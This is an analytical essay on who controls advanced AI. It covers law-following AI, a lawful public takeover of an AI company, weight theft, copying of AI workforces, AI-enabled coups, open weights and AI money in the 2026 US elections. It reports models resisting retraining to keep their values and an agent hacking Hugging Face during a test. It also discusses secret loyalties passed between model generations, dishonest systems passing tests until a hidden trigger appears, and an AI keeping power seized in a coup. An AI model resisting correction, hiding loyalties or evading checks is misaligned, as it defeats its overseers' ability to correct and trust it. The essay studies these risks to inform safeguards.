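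Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

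### Law-following AI

A company that writes the rules for its AI also decides when the AI should stop obeying. In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed using the law to set that limit instead. AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on a person's behalf) would refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. This would limit every operator, whether a customer, an AI company or a government. The requirements would be strictest where the stakes are high, as in government, and would give particular importance to core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

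*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a study of the proposal, explains how the proposal builds on existing law about people who act for others. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is still responsible for it, which discourages employers from having others break the law for them. An AI agent is not deterred by prison, so without a duty to follow the law it could be a more useful accomplice than a human. For example, if a minister told an AI system in the tax office to search an opposition politician's records without legal grounds, a law-following system would refuse, whereas an obedient one would carry out the search.

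For people who want more public control over AI, laws have an important advantage over values written by a company, because a parliament could change what AI systems may do by changing the law, even if all the AI companies remained privately owned. Laws also settle some of the disagreements that make social alignment difficult, because they come from an accepted procedure for making decisions.

But an act can be legal and still harmful. Mark's recommendation system may break no law, so a law-following system could go on polarising users. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that laws made for humans may not cover actions that are harmful only at the speed or scale of AI. Large numbers of trading agents, for example, might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, and it is unclear how to apply intent to software. *Superintelligence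 and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal system will simply adapt to such problems.

Legal limits on an AI system also depend on who makes the law. A government that controlled parliament could legalise the search of the politician's records, and a system that followed every new statute would then carry out the search. O'Keefe et al. emphasise constitutional law, which offers some protection, but a government might change the constitution or appoint loyal judges.

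### A company changes hands overnight

Suppose that a parliament lawfully transfers a frontier AI company to a public agency. The agency now owns the company's shares, data centres and weights, but nobody has retrained the AI system. The agency's staff tell the system to help train a successor under new rules. Meanwhile, a thief has copied the weights to servers abroad and is giving orders to his copy.

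Purely obedient, fixed-value and law-following systems would respond differently. They would also differ in what they did if the agency later abused its position.

| Who gives the order | Obedient system | System with fixed values | Law-following system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency, after the lawful transfer | Obeys | Obeys if it approves of the agency's plans | Obeys if it recognises the transfer |
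| The thief | Obeys | Refuses if it disapproves of his plans | Refuses if it recognises the theft |
| The agency, ordering a crime | Obeys | Refuses if its values forbid the crime | Refuses |
| The agency, ordering something harmful but legal | Obeys | May refuse | Obeys |

A system designed to obey its operator will serve an agency that takes it over as soon as the agency's staff have the passwords. Former managers who still have a password can also keep giving it orders, and a stolen copy will obey the thief just as readily. A system secretly loyal to particular people would behave differently, so checks at handover would have to look for such loyalty.

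The system with fixed values might refuse the thief because he wants to commit fraud, and refuse the agency because it considers the new training rules less safe. It might even prefer a well-meaning thief to an incompetent agency. The public would then own the company without fully controlling its AI. The agency could retrain the system if it only refused orders, but retraining would be much harder if the system also resisted it. Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024 and Sheshadri and colleagues in 2025 found that some models acted to keep their existing values under retraining.

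The law-following system should obey the agency and refuse the thief if it follows the law of the country that made the transfer. But some of the company's data centres may be in another country whose courts do not recognise the transfer, and copies running there could have a legal reason to keep serving the old owners. A court in the first country might suspend the transfer a month later. The system would need a rule for such disputes, perhaps to keep existing services running and make no irreversible changes until the courts had decided. If the government had arrested opposition members before the vote, the system might also have to judge whether the transfer law was valid.

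Claude's constitution combines parts of these designs. Under it, Claude should stop helping a thief. Since Anthropic bases its authority on current laws and norms, a lawful transfer would arguably give the agency the same authority. But the constitution names Anthropic, so Claude might treat the agency as an outsider. Even then, Claude is not supposed to resist retraining, so the agency could change how it behaves.

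A system that is easy to redirect is therefore also easier to misuse, unless it can tell a rightful holder from a wrongful one. Suppose that p is the probability that a new holder is rightful, R is the harm from refusing a rightful holder, and M is the harm from obeying a wrongful one. On average, obeying does less harm than refusing when:

(1 − p) × M < p × R, or p > M ÷ (M + R)

If obeying a thief would be 20 times as harmful as refusing the agency, the system should obey only if it is more than about 95% sure that the holder is rightful. If the agency could get a court order within a week, refusing it would do less harm, so the ratio might be 100 to 1 and the system should be about 99% sure. A strict check is therefore more reasonable when a rightful holder can quickly get a mistaken refusal corrected. Better evidence of who the rightful holder is would reduce both kinds of mistake.

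Refusal gives less protection against the thief than this calculation suggests. If he has the weights and enough computing power (usually a tiny fraction of what the original training took), he can retrain his copy to obey him. A system that could resist retraining might stop him, but it might also stop the public agency. Securing the weights is a better defence because it makes theft harder without making a lawful transfer harder.

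Obedience also helps a new owner redirect the system only after the transfer. Until then, an obedient system works for the private owners, who can use it to lobby parliament, prepare lawsuits or hide assets abroad. A law-following system would refuse to hide the assets illegally but would still help with lawful lobbying and lawsuits. The system that is easiest for a new owner to redirect may therefore also be the one that best helps the old owners prevent the transfer.

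## How copying AI systems affects who holds control

A running copy of an AI system here means one instance of the model at work, and a stored copy means a duplicate of its weights. Copying can concentrate control or disperse it. A company with spare chips can quickly start another running copy with the same skills and training as the first. An operator that runs a great many copies gains a large workforce, which obeys it to the extent that its training makes it obedient. If many people hold stored copies, nobody, including the company that trained the model, can control what all the others do with them.

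### How many copies one company can run

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies. A standard approximation gives the number of copies. Let N be the number of weights in the model, D the number of tokens in its training data, T the training time in seconds, and v the number of tokens each running copy writes per second. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average.

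Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 6ND in total. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Therefore:

- operations the chips can do per second = 6ND ÷ T
- operations one running copy needs per second = 2Nv
- number of running copies = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2Nv) = 3D ÷ (Tv)

The size of the model, N, cancels out. A larger model needs more chips to run, but the company also needed more chips to train it.

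Suppose that a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, and that each copy writes 10 tokens a second. The company could then run about 580,000 copies on the same chips, or roughly 110 per employee if it had as many employees as Anthropic. These inputs are only illustrative. At 35 tokens a second, the number of copies falls to about 165,000. With ten times as much training data and the same 90 days, it rises to 5.8 million, because the company would have needed ten times as many chips.

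In practice the number would be lower, partly because chips spend much of their time moving data. To write each token, they have to read the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far from memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gave estimates for Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. In theory, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips could write about 640,000 tokens a second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens each. The estimate fell to 400,000 after Epoch AI adjusted its calculations to match real test runs.

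Longer requests reduce the number of copies much more. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia chips of the two types it studied could write 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. A fortyfold fall would cut 580,000 copies to fewer than 15,000. The copies that most resemble employees work on large projects for days and have to keep track of a lot of text, so they are among the most expensive to run. The company also needs chips to serve its customers and train its next model.

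A company may have many more chips than it used for one training run. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) speculatively estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the growth in data centres could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The abilities of each copy therefore seem more likely to limit an operator's power than the number of copies.

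### Replacing people who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed after three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues, as Anthropic does, that advanced AI could remove this kind of protection, because obedient AI systems could take over the work of soldiers and officials. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because AI systems could replace the strikers.

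Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is only about 0.004%. If 1,000 copies of one AI system do the work instead, each with the same 1% chance, they will tend to make the same decision when they have the same instructions and information. The chance that none of them exposes the plan could then be close to 99%. The operator can also delete a copy that refuses, start another and reword the request, which is impossible with a person.

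A large number of AI copies gives much less protection than the same number of people, even though people are not fully independent and copies are not perfectly identical. People watch what others do and fear punishment, and copies vary at random in their answers and see different information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, similarly told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best systems, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

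Copying an AI system can help prevent illegitimate control as well as enable it. If developers train a model to refuse illegitimate orders, as Anthropic intends with Claude, all the copies may refuse together. A million such copies could be a better safeguard than an army in which only a few soldiers would disobey. This safeguard depends on who can change the training and whether anyone else would notice.

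Employees can limit what a company does. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) predicts that an AGI project will need fewer people than Maven did, and that only a few dozen may be responsible for checking whether the systems are safe. If AI copies could have done the work of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal, the board could have let them leave, and its legal power to dismiss him would have been more effective.

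Replacing employees with copies of an AI system could make private control of a company stronger against resistance from inside but weaker against the state. A government that takes over an AI company today may lose the researchers and what they know. If AI copies did the research, the government would get most of that knowledge with the weights and data centres, and obedient copies would not resign in protest.

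Soldiers are harder to replace with AI than office workers are, because replacing them requires robots. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that companies can copy software almost instantly, but each robot needs physical parts and a factory. Kokotajlo expects an AI company to convert car factories and, at first, to employ millions of people directed by AI systems. Those people could still refuse to cooperate. But Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. A group attempting a coup might also hack robots the military already uses instead of building its own.

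#### Objections to the coup argument

One reader of a summary on the forum LessWrong asked why a company would ever train a completely obedient model when it could train its internal models to refuse to help with a coup. The reader suggested making an unrestricted version only for particular safety tests and deleting the weights afterwards. Someone who replied agreed that this was plausible. Training models to refuse would restore some of the protection that employees provide, but only if the company's leaders could not secretly remove the restrictions.

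Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. They think no single leader could remove some of them, such as government oversight, and that safeguards may also work earlier, by ensuring that a leader never sees a clear opportunity to seize power. They also suggest that powerful people have a reason to support strong protections now, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge. One reader was less hopeful and thought leaders might respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

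Another reader worried as much about hackers as about leaders. A hacker who impersonated a trusted person or altered the training code could gain the same obedient workforce, and there are many more potential hackers than chief executives. If so, limiting access to a few trustworthy people is not enough, and changing the owner would not solve the problem unless the new owner also had good security.

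People also disagree about whether preventing a human takeover could make things worse. Suppose AI systems with their own goals might seize power and destroy all of the future's value, while a human dictator would certainly prevent this but destroy a tenth of that value. If the chance of an AI takeover without a dictator is above 10%, the dictatorship would do less harm on average.

A dictator who seized power using AI might not prevent an AI takeover. Someone who uses AI to stage a coup has to trust it with a great deal of power, and cannot easily ask people to supervise it, because most people oppose the coup. The AI could then keep the power for itself. If it handed the power to the dictator, it was probably safe enough that an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so successful coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. This is a good reason to doubt the simple calculation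 that preventing coups makes AI takeover more likely, though some measures against coups might still increase that risk. Independent audits of AI systems should reduce both risks.

### Checking later versions against a stored original

Loyal copies of an AI system might not stay loyal, because a working system has to learn new facts and skills, and its goals might change as it learns. A stored copy never changes if its owner protects the file. Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution that wants to pursue the same goal for a very long time could use stored copies to detect and correct changes in its working systems' goals.

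Suppose that a foundation owns an AI company and wants its profits to benefit everyone, even after all the current trustees have died. The scheme might work as follows:

1. The foundation trains an AI system to understand this aim in detail, including difficult cases, such as how to divide money between people alive now and later generations. It stores copies of the weights in several countries.
2. Working copies run the company and learn from experience.
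3. When a difficult decision comes up, the foundation starts several fresh copies of the original. It gives them the relevant facts in different orders, asks each for a decision and lets them discuss any disagreement.
4. Other fresh copies supervise the working copies, test them in simulated situations and, if possible, inspect their internal computations. The foundation resets any working copy whose goals have changed.

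In the Forethought essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill describes an AI system that enforces a constitution. He compares checking with the system's stored original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Preserving the file is relatively easy. If an error corrupts a particular bit in 1% of stored copies, and errors in different copies are independent, then the majority of three copies will be wrong about that bit only about 0.03% of the time. More copies make this much rarer, and engineers have more efficient methods of error correction. Storing the copies far apart also protects against losing them all to one fire or earthquake.

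It can be hard to tell a changed goal from a sensible response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of a changed goal. The first is that the system's new wishes plainly contradict what the original said. The second is that the original, after hearing a fair summary of the new system's reasoning, is confident that the new system broke a rule. The third is that the system's conclusion depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. The second sign requires care, because a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible.

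A majority vote among copies can remove random errors but not a mistake that all the copies share. If the foundation trained the original badly, every copy would approve of the same bad decisions. A dishonest system could also pass its tests and wait for a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as a secret password. Finnveden and colleagues suggest watching systems more closely when they receive unusual inputs and examining their internal workings. They are fairly confident in their argument that goals can be stored, but less sure that AI systems can be kept loyal, because they cannot rule out every source of change.

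The scheme also suits a dominant institution better than a company with rivals. The checks are most reliable when the tested system is no more capable than the testers, and a dominant institution can guarantee this by never improving its AI. It can also avoid difficult ideas, or stop technological change altogether. An AI company that stopped improving its AI in 2026 would soon lose its customers. The company could instead have several older copies check each slightly stronger successor, but the argument is then less secure.

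The scheme would work as well for public institutions as for private owners. Founders could use it to preserve their own power, and a parliament could use it to preserve a rule that citizens must vote on any change of ownership. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. This would fix how decisions are made while leaving the decisions themselves open to change.

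### Weights that anyone can download

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to selected researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it had no way to find and delete the ones on private computers.

A company that publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies people download. They can store the weights offline, share them, run them without contacting the company, and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The company may still hold copyright or other legal rights, and a court can order websites to take the files down, but neither gives the company control over existing copies. If 10,000 people have the weights and a state independently has a 99.9% chance of finding and deleting each person's copy, the chance that it deletes them all is only about 0.005%, and one remaining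 copy is enough to replace all the others.

A company or public agency can publish a closed model's weights later, but once the weights are public, nobody can make the model closed again. The order of events therefore matters a great deal. For example, a state that takes over a company can choose whether to keep the company's model secret or release it only if the weights have not already been published.

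Publishing a model's weights prevents a monopoly on the model, because a government, a university or a rival company can run it without permission. It also prevents a later public takeover from giving the state sole control. A state that only wants to use the model doesn't need a takeover, since it can download the weights like everyone else. But even after a takeover, the state cannot decide who else may use the model or ensure that every copy follows new rules.

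Copying a model's weights does not give anyone more chips to run it on. At the size Epoch AI assumed, the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, far more than the working memory of an ordinary computer. If one company has 100 times as many chips as another, it can run about 100 times as many copies of the same model. A state can also regulate large data centres and require companies to stop offering the model as a service. It would still struggle to stop a small group from running a few copies, but that group would not have a workforce of 580,000.

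#### How far open-weight models are behind

The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so publishing model weights has not given everyone access to the newest capabilities. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap was similar in 2026, the best models people could download that autumn were roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling that summer.

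Open-weight models probably lag further behind companies' internal models than behind their released ones. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before a company announced it. Adding this to a three-month lag would put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best internal models. This is a rough estimate, and delays between announcement and release complicate it. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, the same lag could also mean a much larger difference in capability.

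Open weights limit a leading company's monopoly to its newest models. A state that took over the company could still gain sole control of its unreleased models, provided nobody had stolen them, but not of older models already in circulation. If open-weight models no longer lagged behind the leading ones, neither the company nor the state could have sole control of any leading model for long.

Outsiders can learn about AI systems without getting the weights. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he expected it to intensify the race between companies, but he now thinks they are racing about as hard as they can anyway. He proposes that companies tell the public what their latest systems can do and let outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. A company or government could later reverse this policy, unlike a decision to publish the weights.

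### When the first copies become outdated

The first copies of a powerful AI system may not settle who controls AI for long, even if they are in use everywhere and obey their existing operators, because models go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance on five tests has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. A company still using its old copies would soon pay far more than its rivals for the same work.

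Chips last longer than the models that run on them, so a company can stop the old copies and use the same chips to run or train a new model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre at the time could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. A public agency that took over such a data centre could replace the old owner's AI system with an open-weight model at once and train its own later, if it had people or AI systems with the necessary skills.

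An early lead in chips also fades if the owner stops buying them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4 times a year. A company that had half of that capacity and bought no more chips would have about 4% of it two years later. Lasting control therefore depends more on continued access to chips, money and skilled work than on the number of copies already running. Early copies can still matter because a company may be able to use what they earn to pay for chips and skilled work.

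Early copies could also influence their successors directly. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who orders AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, with each generation then doing the same to the next. The loyalty could outlast the original model, which might be obsolete within a year. If each generation had an 80% chance of passing the loyalty on undetected, it would survive ten generations only about 11% of the time, compared with about 90% if the chance were 99%. Outside experts who are technically far behind the company might well miss the hidden loyalty, so independent access to new models is important while they are still in development.

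A coup also takes much less time than a model does to become outdated. A group that had the best AI systems for three months could use them to seize the government and then take control of the data centres where its rivals would have trained better systems.

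## Whether private control of AI reinforces itself

Private control of AI could last for a long time without a coup if each year of control gave owners better means of keeping it. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. AI companies use their earnings to buy computing power, which lets them build better systems and earn more.
2. Better systems speed up AI research, so the leading companies pull further ahead.
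3. Customers and governments come to depend on these systems.
4. Owners spend part of the proceeds on keeping the law favourable to them.
5. As AI replaces human labour, workers and voters lose the bargaining power that won them a share of wealth in the past.

If all five are true, public or shared control becomes less likely each year, until few realistic ways to bring it about remain. But a state could still tax or buy a dominant company, so the argument also needs a reason why states would not act, such as the owners' political influence or the public's loss of bargaining power.

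### Do earnings lead to a larger lead?

Marciniak describes a loop in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance the next data centres. But such a loop can make a lead grow or shrink. Suppose one company has k times as much computing power as its rival, and after a round of training, selling and buying chips it has k^g times as much. The exponent g measures how much of the advantage carries over.

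If the company starts with twice its rival's computing power and g is 1.2, it has about 2.3 times as much as its rival after one round and 73 times as much after ten. If g is 0.8, it has only 8% more than its rival after ten rounds. The loop exists in both cases, but it produces lock-in only if g is greater than 1.

The best evidence on g comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models usually matched the performance of the best closed models within three to six months, and that the delay was shrinking. A lead in capability therefore seems to fade quickly, which suggests that g is low.

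However, even a small lead in capability can earn a company a great deal. Closed models scored only about 10% better on important tests and cost six times as much on average, yet they handled about 80% of the tokens and took over 95% of the revenue. This suggests a higher g, because makers of open models have little income to spend on chips.

These figures are from May to September 2025, and OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan. They also leave out chatbot subscriptions. In a later snapshot of OpenRouter's traffic, open models produced about 69% of the tokens. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would have brought in about 73% of the revenue, so the companies that make them can keep most of the income even after losing most of the usage.

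AI companies also buy much of their computing power with investors' money. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering.

Outside money makes it easier for newcomers to catch up. Musk founded xAI in 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular, and by the end of 2024 it had one of the world's largest AI data centres. Investors could also stop the loop if they lost confidence in future profits. Because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly, a leading company has to keep building better models to protect its income.

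### When the leader changes but the kind of owner does not

OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Google took first place there in August 2024, and the lead has changed hands several times since. These changes are good evidence that no company had locked in its lead, but all three companies were privately owned.

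Suppose that each year the leading company has a 40% chance of losing its place to a private rival and a 1% chance of losing it to a public laboratory. Over ten years, the chance that the same company leads without a break is about 0.5%, but the chance that the leader is always a private company is about 90%.

There is also less turnover among the suppliers. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), three companies hold roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. These companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) can earn money from data centres whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better model, and each owns shares in at least one of the two.

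A public project would have to compete with the combined investment of all these companies. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than 1% of US national income. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4%, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). A rich state could afford to spend this much, but its parliament would have to approve the money every year, while the companies can get theirs from customers and investors.

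Competition might make private ownership more secure. It lowers prices and gives customers a choice, so voters have less reason to want a public takeover. But it also leaves each company with less profit to spend on politics, and rivals may want different laws.

### When AI speeds up AI research

When AI speeds up research, the leader's lead grows only if its systems speed up its research more than the follower's do. Suppose a follower is six months behind at the normal rate of progress, and AI then makes both work three times as fast. The follower can now cover those six months of progress in two months.

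If the leader starts 6 months ahead and works at three times the normal speed while the follower works at twice the normal speed, in a year the leader makes 36 months of normal progress and the follower makes 24. The gap grows from 6 months of normal progress to 18, which the follower would need nine months to cover at its new speed.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that software progress could accelerate even without more chips. This requires each doubling of the total research ever done to at least double the efficiency of AI software. Each improvement would then let the same chips do enough extra research to produce the next one at least as quickly. The argument is weaker if researchers need large experiments, because the number of chips would then limit their progress. A leader with more chips would still be ahead, but only through the advantage its spending had already given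 it.

The leader can also pull further ahead if it keeps its best research tools to itself instead of selling them, because rivals then have to rely on older systems or build their own. Employees who change jobs and researchers who publish their methods help rivals catch up.

The shrinking delay in Nagle and Yue's data is only weak evidence against a widening lead, because AI did much less of the research in 2025 than it may do later. If leads do widen, a publicly owned laboratory that could buy only released systems would fall behind all the leading private companies, even if there were several, unless the government could make them share their internal systems.

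### How hard it is to leave

A company that builds its software around one AI model may have to rewrite and retest that software before it can use another model. Brookings cites hundreds of applications that faced costly changes when OpenAI altered how developers connected to GPT-3.5. Marciniak adds that customers adapt their data, security procedures and staff training to a provider, especially when it also sells them office software and cloud storage.

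Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. They estimated that switching in all such cases would have saved about $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, or roughly 70% of what customers spent. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Brookings attributes this to closed providers locking in developers, but Nagle and Yue could not separate switching costs from other causes, such as trust in a brand or dislike of foreign models. Customers may also value qualities that the tests do not measure. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open ones. If even these users paid six times as much for closed models, switching costs were probably only part of the reason. The later growth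 of open models on OpenRouter also shows that many developers could switch quite quickly.

Governments can switch suppliers too, though perhaps more slowly. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Within days, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the department. The government was therefore less dependent on Anthropic than on having a private supplier.

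This kind of dependence does not fully protect private owners. A ministry that can't work without an AI system has a strong reason not to shut it down, but the ministry might still want the state to own it. If the state bought the company's shares, the service could continue without interruption, with the same models and staff. Dependence protects owners mainly when they can credibly threaten to withdraw the service, or when officials fear that it would get worse under public ownership.

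### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The rule-driven path dependence that Bebchuk and Roe describe would apply to AI if its owners used their wealth to shape the laws their control depends on. They have tried to influence the law. Two networks of super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, took part in the 2026 midterms.

The Leading the Future network wants light federal regulation. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by an associated group, Public First Action. But *AI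 Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the group could not spend Anthropic's money on elections.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

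The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. Opponents of regulation got the result they wanted even though Public First spent more, so spending alone can't explain it. Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI employees.

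Other results went against the industry. Leading the Future's network spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a strongly Republican state. The side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing sides was crypto money in a single Ohio race. White calls the result of one of the other three races mixed, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, whom supporters of AI regulation had backed, won another.

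Individual donors also spent large sums. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. The Democrats still won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

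Even winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

#### The fight over state laws

The industry's main legislative aim has been a single national standard that would override state AI laws, which it has not achieved. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes several later attempts. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In Connecticut, an industry group asked the governor to veto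 a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November 2026, one of the bill's two sponsors published a revised outline that would keep stricter state laws in force.

While Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had yet ruled on the suits. Companies may therefore be able to weaken a law without winning an election or a case, although other pressures may also have influenced Colorado's decision.

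The industry also benefits when no legislation passes. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If a bill had an independent 50% chance of getting past each of the House, the Senate and the president, its overall chance would be 12.5%. If lobbying reduced each chance to 40%, the overall chance would fall to 6.4%. Because people who want to change ownership have to win at every stage, owners who prefer the current arrangement can benefit from fairly modest influence.

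These disputes were over safety rules, audits and incident reports, not over who should own AI companies. People connected to Anthropic and OpenAI supported opposite sides, but both groups might resist a public takeover, and they could spend far more fighting one than they spent on these disputes. Leading the Future's $54 million is about one three-thousandth of the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone. The midterms are good evidence that AI money could not buy an election in 2026, but the owners have not yet had to defend their ownership.

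### Losing the power to bargain

Wealthy owners have faced hostile voters before and have sometimes had to make large concessions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century partly to prevent revolution. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that in the twentieth century, countries taxed the rich most heavily when they needed mass armies for war. If AI systems could do the work of employees and soldiers, owners and states would have less reason to make such concessions.

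*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence in this way without any AI system or dictator seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Each step towards replacing people may make sense for the company or state that takes it. Chin and colleagues explain in their summary that incentives could lead the economy, culture and the state each to drift away from what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that these changes would reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers lobbied a state that no longer needed those workers' taxes.

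*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published the same year, compares AI to oil. Some governments that get most of their income from oil spend little on educating their people, because they do not need a productive workforce to fund the state. If a state gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a long general strike could bankrupt it. If it gets 5% from wages and the rest from AI companies, it could wait for the strikers to give up.

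Norway is a counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and remains a rich democracy with generous public services. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are established first. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo also followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. But even oil states need people to run schools, hospitals and armies, so AI that could do all of this work may have a larger effect than oil did.

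Votes also do not depend on having a job. A person whose labour is worthless can still help elect a government that taxes AI companies, and American voters were able to punish candidates in 2026. The premise is therefore a prediction about later systems, and it holds only if those in power can ignore or manipulate elections as well as strikes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 put the chance that centralisation of power would cause catastrophic harm within five years above 10%, even with practical safeguards. They gave a similar warning about inequality and unemployment. But these are subjective judgements, and the survey was not specifically about private companies.

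### Capital after full automation

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to become more concentrated when the return on capital is higher than economic growth. Many economists objected that capital needs workers. If a factory doubles its machines but not its staff, the extra machines are worth less and each worker is worth more, so wages rise too.

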